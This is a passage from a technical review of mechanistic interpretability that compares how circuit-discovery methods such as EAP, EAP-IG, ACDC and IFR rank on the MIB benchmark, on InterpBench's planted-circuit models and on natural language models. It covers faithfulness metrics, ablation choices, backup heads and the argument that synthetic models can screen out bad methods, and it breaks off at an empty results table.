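The hybrid ensemble has the best or joint best CPR in all three columns. It leads EAP-IG-inputs by 0.54 on GPT-2 but by only 0.04 on the multiple-choice questions, and it barely beats EActP on GPT-2. Its CMD is better than that of EAP-IG-inputs only on the multiple-choice questions. The submission by Nikankin and colleagues scores about the same as the baselines in these columns, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama its CMD is 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method clearly wins and that the best one seems to depend on the metric.

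IPE shows the same pattern as EActP. It is among the best methods on GPT-2, but its CPR on Qwen is only slightly above the 0.28 that random scores get. Adding IPE to the ten methods in MIB lowers the correlation between GPT-2 and Qwen on the private test set from 0.50 to 0.26. Both IPE and EActP measure the effect of real interventions on one edge or path at a time, while most of the other methods use gradients. This similarity makes it harder to dismiss EActP's result on Qwen as an accident. Both methods may also have suffered from too few examples, since real interventions are slow.

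The results table has a column for the planted IOI model, but it is blank for every submission. This is a shame, because the model is tiny compared with GPT-2, and scoring the submissions on it would have added several methods to the comparison between synthetic and natural models.

### Other models and tasks

Seven of MIB's methods ran on all eleven combinations of natural model and task, which gives 55 pairs of rankings. The seven are EAP with counterfactual ablation, EAP with mean ablation, both versions of EAP-IG, NAP, NAP-IG and IFR. The table gives the median correlation for each kind of comparison, with the range in brackets.

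| Comparison | Pairs | CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI in different models | 6 | 0.96 (0.93 to 1.00) | 0.67 (0.38 to 0.86) |
| Different tasks in Llama-3.1 | 10 | 0.80 (0.67 to 0.93) | 0.45 (−0.27 to 0.85) |
| All combinations | 55 | 0.90 (0.56 to 1.00) | 0.55 (−0.40 to 0.90) |

The four models rank the methods almost identically on IOI when the methods are scored by CMD. Qwen and Gemma give the same ranking of all seven methods, and only one of the 21 pairs, EAP with mean ablation and NAP-IG, changes order between any of the models. The task affects the ranking more than the model does, since rankings for different tasks in Llama agree less than rankings for IOI in different models. A planted IOI model is therefore more likely to predict the ranking on IOI in an unfamiliar language model than the ranking on science questions in a familiar one.

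For the same seven methods, the planted model's ranking correlates with the natural models' CMD rankings on IOI at 0.47 to 0.67, well below the 0.93 to 1.00 among natural models. However, the planted model's ranking uses AUROC, and a change of measure alone can lower the correlation this much. Between CMD and CPR rankings of the seven methods on the same model and task, the correlation ranges from −0.11 to 0.89, with a median of 0.74.

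The high CMD correlations also come mostly from large gaps between groups of methods. Counterfactual EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG rank above the other methods on almost every task, usually by a wide margin, but their order relative to one another varies. EAP-IG-inputs has a lower CMD than EAP in four of the eleven combinations, has a higher one in three, and ties with it in four.

This makes it hard to predict which method will do best on one natural model even from results on another. EAP-IG-activations has the best or joint best CMD on IOI in three of the four models, including Llama, but it is well behind plain EAP on the ARC science questions in Llama. Testing the methods on Llama with IOI alone would not have revealed this. The task alone doesn't explain the gap, since the two methods tie at 0.04 on the easy ARC questions in Gemma.

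Plain EAP, which needs the least compute of the three methods, has the best or joint best CMD on four of the five Llama tasks. Some of that lead is probably luck, because its CMD on the easy ARC questions worsens from 0.11 to 0.20 on the private test set, where EAP-IG-inputs scores 0.10.

### Rankings by CPR

CPR rankings are much less consistent than CMD rankings. Counterfactual EAP ranks third of the seven methods on IOI in GPT-2 but last on IOI in Qwen. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, the two node methods take the top two places, and the ranking has a slightly negative correlation with the ranking for every other Llama task. The Llama multiple-choice ranking has a correlation of 0.75 with the Gemma multiple-choice ranking, so the difference is probably due at least partly to the task.

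CPR also depends on how the circuit is built from the edge scores. Nikankin and colleagues reran EAP-IG as a baseline and built circuits by a greedy search back from the output, whereas in MIB, Mueller and colleagues mostly took the top-scoring edges. On IOI in GPT-2, the CPR was 2.49 in the rerun and 1.85 in MIB, a difference about as large as that between EAP-IG-inputs and EAP in MIB. On Gemma, it was 5.62 in the rerun and 3.20 in MIB. The search may not explain the whole difference, since Mondorf and colleagues report that they could not reproduce MIB's baselines precisely.

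One of Nikankin and colleagues' techniques shows that a change can improve CPR while making CMD much worse. They resampled the training prompts ten times, computed the edge scores on each sample, and discarded edges whose scores were not consistently positive or negative. On IOI in Qwen, this raised CPR from 2.26 to 2.62 on the validation data, a clear improvement, but it also raised CMD from 0.025 to 0.285, which is more than ten times worse.

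Miller and colleagues warned a year before MIB that faithfulness scores depend on details of the ablation. MIB fixes those details, but the ranking of methods still depends on how one summarises the faithfulness curve.

### Circuits that outperform the model

CPR is so unstable partly because it rewards overshoot (a faithfulness above 1), which CMD penalises. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, propose a measure that does neither, the circuit recognition score or CRS:

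$$
\text{CRS}(h) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \min\{1, h(\ell_j)\}}{\sum_j w_j}.
$$

Here $h(\ell_j)$ is the score of the circuit of size $\ell_j$, for example its faithfulness. The cap at 1 removes any credit for exceeding 1. The weight $w_j$ is the spacing between neighbouring sizes on a logarithmic scale, so going from 1% to 2% of the model counts as much as going from 10% to 20%. At MIB's ten sizes, the five smallest circuits get half of the total weight, compared with 3.4% in CPR and CMD.

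Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare two rankings of Qwen3-1.7B's components on a subject-verb agreement task. The first recovers the behaviour from the smallest circuits onward. The second recovers nothing until the circuit has about 1% of the components, and then overshoots. The second ranking scores better on CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and slightly better on CMD (0.05 against 0.06, where lower is better), while the first scores better on CRS (0.76 against 0.59). The first ranking is clearly better for someone who wants a small circuit to study.

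Because CMD gives small circuits little weight, it can also hide differences between established methods. *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) compares EAP and EAP-IG on IOI and reports that EAP-IG's circuits exceed a faithfulness of 0.8 with about 800 edges, while EAP's peak below 0.6. These circuits have 1% to 2% of the model's edges, so this difference in faithfulness would barely change a CMD score.

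The largest disagreement between measures concerns MAttr, a method from *Matryoshka attribution* (2026). Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared MAttr's published circuits for MIB with those of their own method, JuntaLearner, on twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr has the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot, and it is also ahead on faithfulness by CRS, because its average curve rises a little earlier. But it does much worse on CMD, where lower is better. Its average CMD is about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner and about 0.7 for random edge scores in MIB.

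### Removing a circuit instead of isolating it

A model may not need a faithful circuit, since other components can take over when it is gone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore also measure necessity, which they call kill. They ablate the circuit, leave the rest of the model alone, and calculate

$$
\text{Kill} = \frac{m(N) - m(N \setminus C)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},
$$

where $m(N \setminus C)$ is the task metric after ablating only the circuit. A kill of 1 means that removing the circuit does as much damage as ablating every candidate component.

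A method could score well on kill by picking components that the model needs for every task. The third measure, net, is meant to penalize this by subtracting the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the target task. If removing an IOI circuit destroys 90% of performance on IOI, 20% on arithmetic and 40% on subject-verb agreement, the circuit's net score is 0.9 − 0.3, or 0.6.

The tests of these methods covered five tasks in each of GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with attention heads as the only candidates. The baselines include exact patching of each head, the head-level equivalent of EActP. JuntaLearner gives each head a trainable number and samples sets of heads, picking heads with higher numbers more often. It patches all the heads in a set together, then adjusts the numbers to favour sets that do more damage when patched. The sets shrink during training, from 20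 heads to one in GPT-2. MAttr instead trains by keeping a set and patching everything else.

The table gives the mean CRS over the fifteen combinations. A "signed" ranking puts heads with large negative scores last, and an "absolute" ranking ignores the sign.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, default | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
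| Exact patching, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Exact patching, absolute | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG, absolute | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| EAP, absolute | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

The three rankings are similar, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.95. Averaging over fifteen combinations seems to remove much of the instability seen on single tasks. MAttr ranks fourth on faithfulness but sixth on kill and net, which fits its training objective. It beats JuntaLearner's default on faithfulness in eight of the fifteen combinations, but loses to it on kill in twelve and on net in thirteen.

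JuntaLearner's lead deserves some caution because its developers designed the measures and it trains on something close to kill. The tuned row also uses the highest-scoring configuration for each task and measure, so its scores are bound to be high. The default row is a fairer comparison, and its scores are nearly the same as those of signed exact patching.

Exact patching does well here, unlike EActP on Qwen in MIB. The two experiments differ in the version of Qwen, the components and the measure, but the result here suggests that patching components one at a time can work on models other than GPT-2.

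For EAP, the sign matters more than most choices of method. Ignoring the sign lowers EAP's kill score by 0.17, while switching from signed EAP to JuntaLearner's default raises the score by only 0.09. Comparing two studies that treat the sign differently could therefore give a misleading ranking of methods.

The most surprising result is that signed EAP beats signed EAP-IG on all three measures. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced EAP-IG in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) because it found more faithful circuits than EAP, and in MIB, EAP-IG-inputs has a higher CPR than EAP in all eleven combinations. Scoring whole heads instead of edges is a more likely reason for the difference than the heavier weight on small circuits, since EAP-IG did well with 800 edges on IOI. On Qwen3, signed EAP-IG also seems to find heads that matter for many tasks. Its top heads overlap much more between tasks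 than those of exact patching (0.28 against 0.12), and its net score is negative on three of five tasks despite its high kill scores.

### Different prompts

Edge scores also vary with the prompts. When Nikankin and colleagues computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples from the same training data, 9.1% of edges with non-negligible scores changed sign between samples for IOI in GPT-2, and 6.5% did for multiple-choice questions in Qwen. So an edge in a circuit can look helpful on one sample of prompts and harmful on another, even without changes to the wording or the counterfactuals. The much larger differences Mahale found between IOI circuits came from varying the wording, the counterfactuals and several other choices together.

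The ranking of methods is more stable than the circuits. On IOI, the CMD rankings from MIB's public and private test sets correlate at 0.97 for GPT-2 and 0.98 for Qwen, although the private set uses different names and objects. This only tests whether the scores of existing circuits hold up on new prompts, not whether the methods would keep their order if one also ran discovery on them.

Small gaps are still unreliable. For IOI in GPT-2, the baseline in Nikankin and colleagues' paper has a CMD of 0.041 on validation prompts and 0.031 on test prompts. That 0.01 difference is as large as the gap in MIB between the best method on GPT-2 and the four tied for second. Multiple-choice scores are probably noisier, because each of MIB's test sets for that task has only 50 questions.

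CPR can change far more. On the hard ARC questions in Llama, counterfactual EAP's CPR falls from 0.82 on the public set to 0.26 on the private one. Most other edge methods' CPR falls by similar amounts, while their CMD hardly changes. A CPR drop this large between two samples of the same kind of question looks more like an evaluation error than a property of the methods.

### Which orderings are firm

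Seven methods ran on all eleven combinations of model and task in MIB. They form 21 pairs, 12 of which have the same order by CMD in every combination. In seven of these 12 pairs, an edge method ranks ahead of a node method, and the weighted edge count favours edge methods. In another, EAP with counterfactual ablation ranks ahead of EAP with mean ablation, and the choice of ablation in the evaluation favours the counterfactual version. In the other four, edge attribution methods rank ahead of IFR.

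By CPR, only four pairs of methods keep the same order for every model and task on the public test set. EAP-IG-inputs beats IFR and both versions of EAP, and EAP-IG-activations beats IFR. The lead of the two EAP-IG methods over IFR is therefore the only result that holds for every model, task and measure on the public data. On the private set, it does not hold by CPR for Llama on the ARC questions, where IFR beats EAP-IG-activations on the easy questions (0.37 against 0.27) and comes first in the suspicious column for the hard ones.

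A synthetic model should at least reproduce this result. The planted IOI model does so only in part, because EAP-IG-inputs and IFR tie on it. It is also reasonable to expect a synthetic model to rank an edge method above its node version, provided that circuit size is measured in edges. Expecting EAP-IG-inputs to beat EAP is reasonable for edge circuits scored by CPR, but not for CMD or for circuits made of heads.

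A synthetic model shouldn't be faulted for failing to predict the order of EAP, the two versions of EAP-IG and UGS on some natural model, because rankings on other natural models also fail to predict it. Even within Qwen, UGS ranks third of ten by CMD on IOI but sixth on multiple-choice questions. Synthetic models also shouldn't be judged on EActP's rank until someone reruns it on Qwen with as many examples as the other methods had.

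## Which differences between synthetic and natural models move the rankings

A synthetic model can be realistic because its weights and activations resemble a natural model's, or because the same circuit-discovery methods perform best on both. Only the second kind of realism makes a synthetic ranking useful. ACDC could outperform EAP on a synthetic model with ordinary weights even if EAP does better on language models, and a very artificial model could still produce the right order.

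### InterpBench's realism tests

Gupta and colleagues wanted to show that planted-circuit models are more realistic than the compiled models they come from, so they trained ordinary transformers on the same tasks, with no circuit imposed, for comparison. These transformers are natural models, but they are tiny and each performs a single algorithmic task, so they are much easier to resemble than GPT-2.

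For the program that computes the fraction of tokens that are x, Gupta and colleagues made a histogram of each model's weights and measured the KL divergence between the histograms. They also ran ACDC on the models at a range of thresholds, replaced everything rejected at each threshold with its mean activation, and correlated the resulting accuracies between models. In 11 randomly chosen tasks, the planted model's accuracies correlated more strongly with the natural model's than the compiled model's did. The table gives the averages they report for five tasks, along with results for models trained without the strictness loss (IIT only).

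| Model | Weight divergence from natural model | Correlation with natural model under ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Planted | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| IIT only | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The weight comparison is weak evidence even for the first kind of realism, because shuffling the entries of a weight matrix would destroy what the matrix computes without changing its histogram.

The ACDC test is more relevant to rankings because it measures how a method behaves. But it covers only one method, so it can't show that methods rank in the same order on synthetic and natural models. ACDC could produce identical accuracy curves on a planted and a natural model while EAP worked well on one and failed on the other. The models in this test also had the same architecture as the compiled ones, without the extra heads that the released models have.

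Gupta and colleagues had most of what they needed for a better test. They could have run all five of their methods on the compiled, planted and natural versions of each task and scored every circuit by accuracy after ablation, which doesn't require knowing the true circuit. The task, architecture and measure would stay fixed, so the results would show directly whether the rankings on planted models are closer to those on natural models than the rankings on compiled models are.

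The IIT-only models came slightly closer to the natural ones on both measures. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this is because training leaves many of their components unrestricted, though they consider the differences too small to support substantial claims. If the effect is real, it comes with a trade-off, because the same unrestricted components leave IIT-only models without a reliable ground truth.

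### Ablating everything outside the circuit

If a planted circuit fully determines a model's output, ablating everything else should not change that output. In the 16 main InterpBench models, this ablation often does change it. With mean ablation, accuracy ranged from 63% to 100% on the 14 classification tasks and was 53% and 0% on the two numerical tasks. The model with 0% computes the fraction of x, and an answer counts as correct if it is within 0.05 of the original. Widening the margin to 0.25 raises accuracy to 84%, but that margin is a quarter of the range of possible answers.

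These losses are surprising because ablating the same components one at a time rarely changes the output. In a model that repeats tokens in a cascading pattern, mean-ablating any single component outside the circuit changed the output less than 1% of the time, while ablating all of them together changed it 36% of the time. Gupta and colleagues note that ablating many components at once can push a model into states it never normally reaches, and they expect realistic models to have the same problem. Training could also be responsible, since in these models it patched only one outside component at a time and never penalised joint effects.

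*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results than earlier tests. It ran the known circuits of ten InterpBench models, replacing all activations outside each circuit with activations from other prompts. The circuits matched the full model's answers 97.3% to 100% of the time. Gupta and colleagues trained all ten models in a later batch, patching many components outside the circuit at once during training. Either the new training or the different ablation could explain the improvement.

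Zero ablation causes problems even when applied to one component at a time. Gupta and colleagues zeroed individual components outside the circuit and found that some had large effects. Most of these had small activations that varied little between inputs, which fits the idea that they contribute a constant. The exceptions included an MLP in the last layer of one model, whose role the researchers could not explain.

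A method that zeroes activations may flag components that matter under zero ablation but are missing from the answer key, and it would lose points for them. On the two compiled models that Conmy and colleagues used, ACDC worked perfectly with zero ablation. Methods based on zero ablation could therefore rank high on compiled models and low on planted ones, and neither ranking would predict their performance on Llama.

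### Very small gradients

Gupta and colleagues inspected their planted models by hand and found very small gradients. They suggest the gradients are small because they trained the models until the models passed every intervention test. They also suggest that the small gradients could explain why EAP and Subnetwork Probing did worse than ACDC, which uses no gradients.

A choice between two answers shows how this could happen. Let *z* be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. The cross-entropy loss and its slope are

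$$
L = \log(1 + e^{-z}), \qquad \frac{dL}{dz} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{z}}.
$$

At *z* = 10, the model gives the correct answer a probability of almost 1, and the slope of the loss is only −0.000045. If patching an edge takes *z* from 10 to −10, with *z* changing in proportion to the activation, the loss rises by 10. EAP multiplies the change of −20 in *z* by the slope at the starting point and estimates a rise of 0.0009. EAP-IG with ten steps also samples slopes where the probability of the correct answer is near or below one half, and it estimates 9.0. This fits the finding that EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC.

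However, small gradients need not spoil a ranking of edges. On a single prompt, a flat loss shrinks every edge's EAP score by the same factor, and AUROC depends only on their order. The ranking changes only if gradients shrink unevenly. A few prompts may dominate the average. A prompt with *z* = 5 has about 150 times the slope of one with *z* = 10, so EAP would mostly reflect the hardest prompts. Some attention heads may also put nearly all their weight on one token. Small changes to the query or key then have almost no effect, so edges that affect where the head attends score lower than edges that carry the information it copies.

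Subnetwork Probing is more vulnerable because even a uniform reduction in the gradient of the task loss affects it. The method balances this gradient against a sparsity penalty of fixed strength, so when the gradient is tiny, the penalty can outweigh it and remove edges that the model needs.

If this explanation is right, planted models make EAP and Subnetwork Probing look worse than they would on language models, which are usually less certain. For example, GPT-2's average logit difference of 3.56 on IOI would give a slope of about −0.028, roughly 600 times as steep as at *z* = 10. But nobody has tested this prediction, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Mueller and colleagues evaluated their planted IOI model with a logit difference, which avoids the flat loss. EAP scored slightly higher than EAP-IG-inputs there, which fits the explanation, but EAP-IG-activations beat both. A simple test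 would be to rerun EAP on the 16 main models with a logit difference instead of cross-entropy.

### Zeros and superposition

In compiled models, most weights and activations are zero. A component that outputs nothing has no effect under any reasonable ablation, so methods don't have to distinguish weak but real effects from noise. This probably makes the task easier for every method and narrows the differences between them, as when both ACDC and Edge Pruning recovered two compiled circuits perfectly. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing their internal vectors, but Gupta and colleagues note that components that are entirely zero remain zero after compression.

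Compiled models also lack superposition. A network has features in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then overlap, so reading one feature picks up some of another. Planted-circuit models have more natural weights, but they probably don't have much superposition either. Gupta and colleagues left out tests of sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating overlapping features, because a model that performs one task has too few features for superposition.

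Superposition could make circuits harder to find. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a preliminary note in which Olah and colleagues argue from toy models that the weights between overlapping features mix the circuit's logic with accidental interference. They conjecture that this makes it harder to recover circuits that hold across prompts, but they express low confidence in the note. The note is also about connections between individual features, whereas the methods in MIB mostly score connections between whole heads and MLPs. It isn't clear that overlap inside a head or MLP would change which method does best.

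Circuits can share weights, just as features can share dimensions. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) points out that in the standard toy model of superposition, features share dimensions but each weight belongs to only one circuit. The paper considers such a separation highly unlikely in real models, because a network can hold only a limited number of circuits if they share no weights. It therefore trains the same small network to output random weighted sums of its inputs, so that each weight may take part in several computations. The experiment tests methods that split up a model's weights, and it doesn't show how overlap affects the ranking of ACDC, EAP or the others.

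### One task per model

Most synthetic models perform only one task, while a language model performs thousands. Gupta and colleagues list this among the main limitations of InterpBench. This difference may explain two of the oddest results in MIB, where mean ablation and IFR score well on the planted IOI model.

EAP multiplies a slope by the difference between a component's original activation and its replacement. When the replacement comes from a counterfactual prompt, whatever the two prompts share cancels out. If both are about a trip to the store, whatever a head encodes about the store adds nothing to its score. Much less cancels when the replacement is the mean activation, because the difference then also includes whatever distinguishes this prompt from the average one. In a language model, that could be a lot of irrelevant information. Components in a model with one task have little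 to encode besides that task, so the mean should work nearly as well as a counterfactual.

The same weakness is worse in IFR, because it scores an edge by its share of a component's input without comparing prompts. A large contribution probably relates to the task in a model that has only one, but in Llama it might relate to grammar, position or the topic of the text.

The data fit this idea well. Excluding EActP, every pair of methods whose order reverses between the planted model and GPT-2 includes IFR or EAP with mean or optimal ablation. These are the only methods compared that find circuits without a counterfactual prompt.

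But this remains a conjecture, and the counterfactual ablation in MIB's faithfulness test could also explain many of these reversals. Rescoring the same circuits with mean ablation would help separate the two explanations. IFR's good score on arithmetic in Llama is also hard to explain if irrelevant information causes its poor score on IOI. And planted IOI models may not be purely single-task, since Gupta and colleagues also trained theirs to predict the other tokens in each sentence.

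Geng and colleagues provide some evidence on how the choice of ablation affects each kind of model. They took known or published circuits, replaced some components with ones from outside the circuit, and compared pairs of the resulting circuits that were the same size. A pair counts as misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score (measured by KL divergence) agrees less often with the full model's answers on new prompts. They varied the ablation used for the faithfulness score, but when testing on new prompts they always replaced ablated activations with activations from other prompts. The table gives the median misranking rate over tasks, calculated from their results.

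| | Activations from other prompts | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural models, 4 tasks | 5.9% | 16.5% | 26.7% |
| Planted models, 10 tasks | 1.9% | 4.5% | 24.5% |

Faithfulness is about three times as likely to misrank a pair of circuits on natural models as on planted ones, except under zero ablation. Some of that difference may come from ties, which count as correct and may be more common on small models. Mean ablation raises the misranking rate by a similar proportion on both kinds of model (nearly 11 percentage points on natural models and less than 3 on planted ones), so the table isn't evidence that mean ablation is a special problem for models with many tasks.

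Faithfulness ranks circuits less reliably on natural models. When Geng and colleagues compared circuits that EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and edge Subnetwork Probing had found on the four natural tasks, the misranking rate was between 13.2% and 24.4%, even when the ablation used replacements from other prompts. They attribute part of the problem to the ablation, which gives components inside the circuit inputs they would not normally get. To test this, they restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 persistent misrankings, and the order reversed in 96. They had selected these cases, so 96% is not an estimate of how many misrankings have this cause.

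Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that EAP-IG picked components in Qwen3 that matter for many tasks. A method also can't be marked down for this when it is tested on a model with only one task.

### Size and weak effects

The computation graphs of Tan and colleagues' 16 test models have 110 to 1,520 edges, with a median of 262, and their circuits have 2 to 66 edges. GPT-2 Small's graph has 32,491 edges. This size difference matters most for methods that test edges one at a time. For each prompt, EActP needs about 300 times as many forward passes on GPT-2 Small as on a 110-edge model, and each pass is also slower. EAP needs the same few passes on both.

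On a small model, researchers can therefore run every method on as many examples as it needs, but on a large one they have to run the slow methods on fewer examples or leave them out. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that exact patching, even with only attention heads as candidates, took seconds to minutes on GPT-2 and Qwen3 but 97 minutes on the slowest task in Llama. So synthetic rankings reflect the accuracy of slow methods under conditions that are impractical on large models.

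Slow methods also need more examples on natural models, because single components have less effect there. Patching a component inside the planted IOI circuit of Gupta and colleagues changes the answer at least 48% of the time, compared with at most 0.1% for one outside it. Patching a head in GPT-2's published IOI circuit changes the answer only 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for a head outside it. A method that measured only whether the answer changes would need about five prompts to separate the two groups by two standard errors on the planted model. On GPT-2, it would need about 400 to separate an average head inside the circuit from an average one outside.

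This is a rough calculation, and methods that measure the change in the logit difference should need fewer prompts. But it supports the suspicion that EActP did badly on Qwen because Mueller and colleagues ran it on too few examples. It does less to explain why EActP came last on the planted IOI model, where the effects are large and extra examples are easy to add.

Small models also make it hard to measure how well a method finds very small circuits. On a graph with 110 edges, MIB's three smallest circuit sizes come to zero edges when rounded down.

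### Backup components

Backup components, like those in GPT-2's IOI circuit, can make methods that test one component at a time underrate the components that normally do the work. Tan and colleagues give a simple definition of such interactions. If $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the changes in the task metric from patching two edges separately, and $\delta_{12}$ is the change from patching both, the interaction is

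$$
I = \delta_{12} - \delta_1 - \delta_2.
$$

If patching a primary edge lowers the metric by 0.1, patching its backup does nothing, and patching both lowers it by 2, the interaction is −1.9. Scores based on patching each edge separately miss nearly all of the joint effect.

Tan and colleagues also prove that, when the patches are small, the interaction between two edges into the same component depends mainly on how the slope of the metric changes with the component's input. Plain EAP doesn't capture this because it measures the slope at only one point. EAP-IG captures some of it, but divides the result into one score per edge, so it can't show that two edges matter only together.

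Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the distortion in GPT-2. Patching the backup name movers alone had an effect of 0.74, compared with only 0.14 for the primary name movers. They then held some components downstream of the patch at their original values, so that those components could not compensate, and averaged over different choices of which to hold. With this correction, the primary heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

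Compensation explains why the primary heads score so low when patched alone, but not why the backup heads score 0.74, since patching an idle head should make little difference. Either the backup heads also contribute in the intact model, or the activations copied from the second prompt introduce a signal of their own.

Compiled models contain only what the program specifies, so they have backup components only if somebody writes them in. Planted models may have some by accident. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) speculate that two heads outside the circuit could both learn the task, because the original training patches only one of them at a time and the other can still perform it. To prevent this, they randomly patched many outside components, a method Gupta and colleagues adopted for their later models. Such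 backups could explain the large joint effects in the 16 main models, but so could the unusual activations that heavy ablation produces.

Self-repair can't explain the largest disagreement between the two rankings. If it were a major cause of ranking changes, exact patching (EActP) should do well on synthetic models and badly on natural ones. In MIB, EActP instead comes last on the planted IOI model and first by CMD on GPT-2, where the backup heads are known to exist.

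Correcting for backups also hasn't clearly improved the circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried holding downstream components fixed while training JuntaLearner. Judging by a statistical model fitted to their runs, holding all of these components fixed lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3, it raised the score for task specificity but lowered the other two by more. Patching heads in large groups early in training, which also exposes backups, seemed to help on every model, but each estimated gain was less than one standard deviation. So researchers have shown that backups distort the scores of individual heads, but not that backups change which method finds the best circuits.

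### Attempts to build more natural synthetic models

Planted models lack polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Anders and Garriga-Alonso made the most direct attempt to add them to a model whose circuits are known. They wrote circuits for four tasks, such as checking whether brackets balance and removing repeated letters, then trained several of these circuits into one transformer. A token at the start of the input identifies the task, and one attention head reads it. The circuits use separate heads but share MLPs.

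They hoped that sharing would lead to polysemantic neurons, but ran out of time to check. They also didn't run any circuit-discovery methods on the models. Doing so would be a good test of the idea that mean ablation and IFR look better than they should when a model has only one task. If the idea is right, both should do worse relative to other methods when a model goes from one circuit to several.

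The work was difficult even at this scale. Patching the task token, for example, can leave a letter in the input to a task that only has brackets, so Anders and Garriga-Alonso had to replace such tokens with random valid ones. While looking for tasks to reuse, they reviewed the InterpBench models and concluded that some tasks didn't work as intended and others were pure memorisation. They considered five of the public models the most robust. All five are among the 16 main models on which Gupta and colleagues ranked methods, so results on some of the other 11 may be poor evidence of how methods handle real algorithms.

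More recent projects have mostly extended InterpBench in other directions. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) took 84 planted circuits and added descriptions of what 163 components do, to test whether AI agents can explain a circuit that has already been found. They also tried their agent on an arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, which shows that the same procedure can run on a natural model, but they did not rank discovery methods. Tan and colleagues added planted models that still have one task each, and they leave tests on larger natural models to future work.

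None of these projects has shown that its models predict natural-model rankings better than the original ones do. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still lists the transfer of synthetic results to natural models as an open concern.

Making synthetic models more complex could also make it less certain which circuits they contain. Anders and Garriga-Alonso raise this problem for sparse autoencoders. If an autoencoder fails to find the expected features in a model trained to contain them, the autoencoder may be bad, or the training may not have produced the intended circuit. A circuit-discovery method's poor score on a model with many overlapping circuits would be ambiguous in the same way.

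## The argument that synthetic models screen out bad methods

A synthetic model could be useful for screening out methods that don't work at all, even if it doesn't predict which method works best on Llama. Gupta and colleagues defend InterpBench on these grounds. They concede that their results may not carry over to the larger models people care about, because their models are very small and each has only one algorithmic circuit. But they argue that a method that can't retrieve accurate circuits on InterpBench won't give faithful results on state-of-the-art language models.

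They call this a "worst-case analysis", but the argument depends on InterpBench being close to the best case for a method. The network is tiny, does one task, and is known to contain the circuit.

Gupta and colleagues claim only that their models are good for screening, that is, for rejecting methods that fail on them. This is weaker than claiming that the models can be used for certification, where passing counts as evidence that a method will work on natural models, and it should be easier to defend.

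### What the argument assumes

The argument needs three premises:

1. The synthetic model is easier than the natural one in every respect that matters to the method.
2. A method that fails on the easier model will also fail on the harder one.
3. The test measures failure correctly.

The argument depends on the word "every" in the first premise. A planted-circuit model is easier than Llama in most ways, but if it is harder in even one way that affects a method, the method can fail on the planted model and work on Llama.

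The second premise almost follows from the first, as long as "fail" means the same thing on both models, but in practice it often doesn't. Gupta and colleagues compare methods with one another, and a method that comes last out of five may still find accurate circuits.

Compiled models probably don't satisfy the first premise, partly because their weights are unnatural, which Gupta and colleagues themselves call a "very concrete threat to the validity" of any evaluation that uses such models. For example, ACDC with counterfactual ablation did badly on the compiled program that reverses a list, but with the KL objective it came first on all three natural tasks with hand-found circuits in Conmy and colleagues' evaluation.

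### Why a pass would certify nothing

If all three premises were true, a method that failed on the synthetic model would certainly fail on the natural one. But a bad method could still pass, because the synthetic model may lack whatever makes the method fail elsewhere. For example, a tendency to pick out components that are active on every task wouldn't hurt a method's results on a model with only one task.

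A pass could still be good evidence, depending on how many bad methods also pass. If good methods never fail and a share *q* of bad methods pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a method is good by 1/*q*. The odds go up tenfold if one bad method in ten passes, and don't change if they all pass. The three premises don't limit *q*, so someone has to measure it by running methods on both kinds of model.

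### Plain EAP as a test of whether synthetic models are easier

Gupta and colleagues found that all four other methods in their comparison clearly beat EAP, and they suspect that unusually small gradients were the cause. Anyone who accepted the screening argument without qualification would have stopped using EAP.

Screening out EAP would have been a mistake for some purposes. In MIB, EAP with counterfactual ablation is within 0.01 of the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 and has the best or joint best CMD on four of the five Llama tasks. If small gradients are the cause, a tiny planted model is harder for EAP than a language model with 8 billion parameters, and the argument's first premise is false.

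But the warning about EAP had some basis. On IOI in Qwen, EAP's CMD is much worse than the best method's (0.15 against 0.01), and *Have Faith in Faithfulness* found EAP's circuits less faithful than those of EAP-IG.

Geng and colleagues provide a cleaner test because they ran four methods on both kinds of model and scored the circuits in nearly the same way on each. They ran each method with 30 random seeds per task and 100 prompts per run, and required its circuits to be the same size as the known or published one. They then replaced the activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, and counted how often the circuit's answer on new prompts matched the full model's. For Greater-Than, they instead counted how often the circuit named a later year. The table gives the results in percent. In the acronym task, GPT-2 Small has to predict the letters of an acronym.

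| | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge Subnetwork Probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
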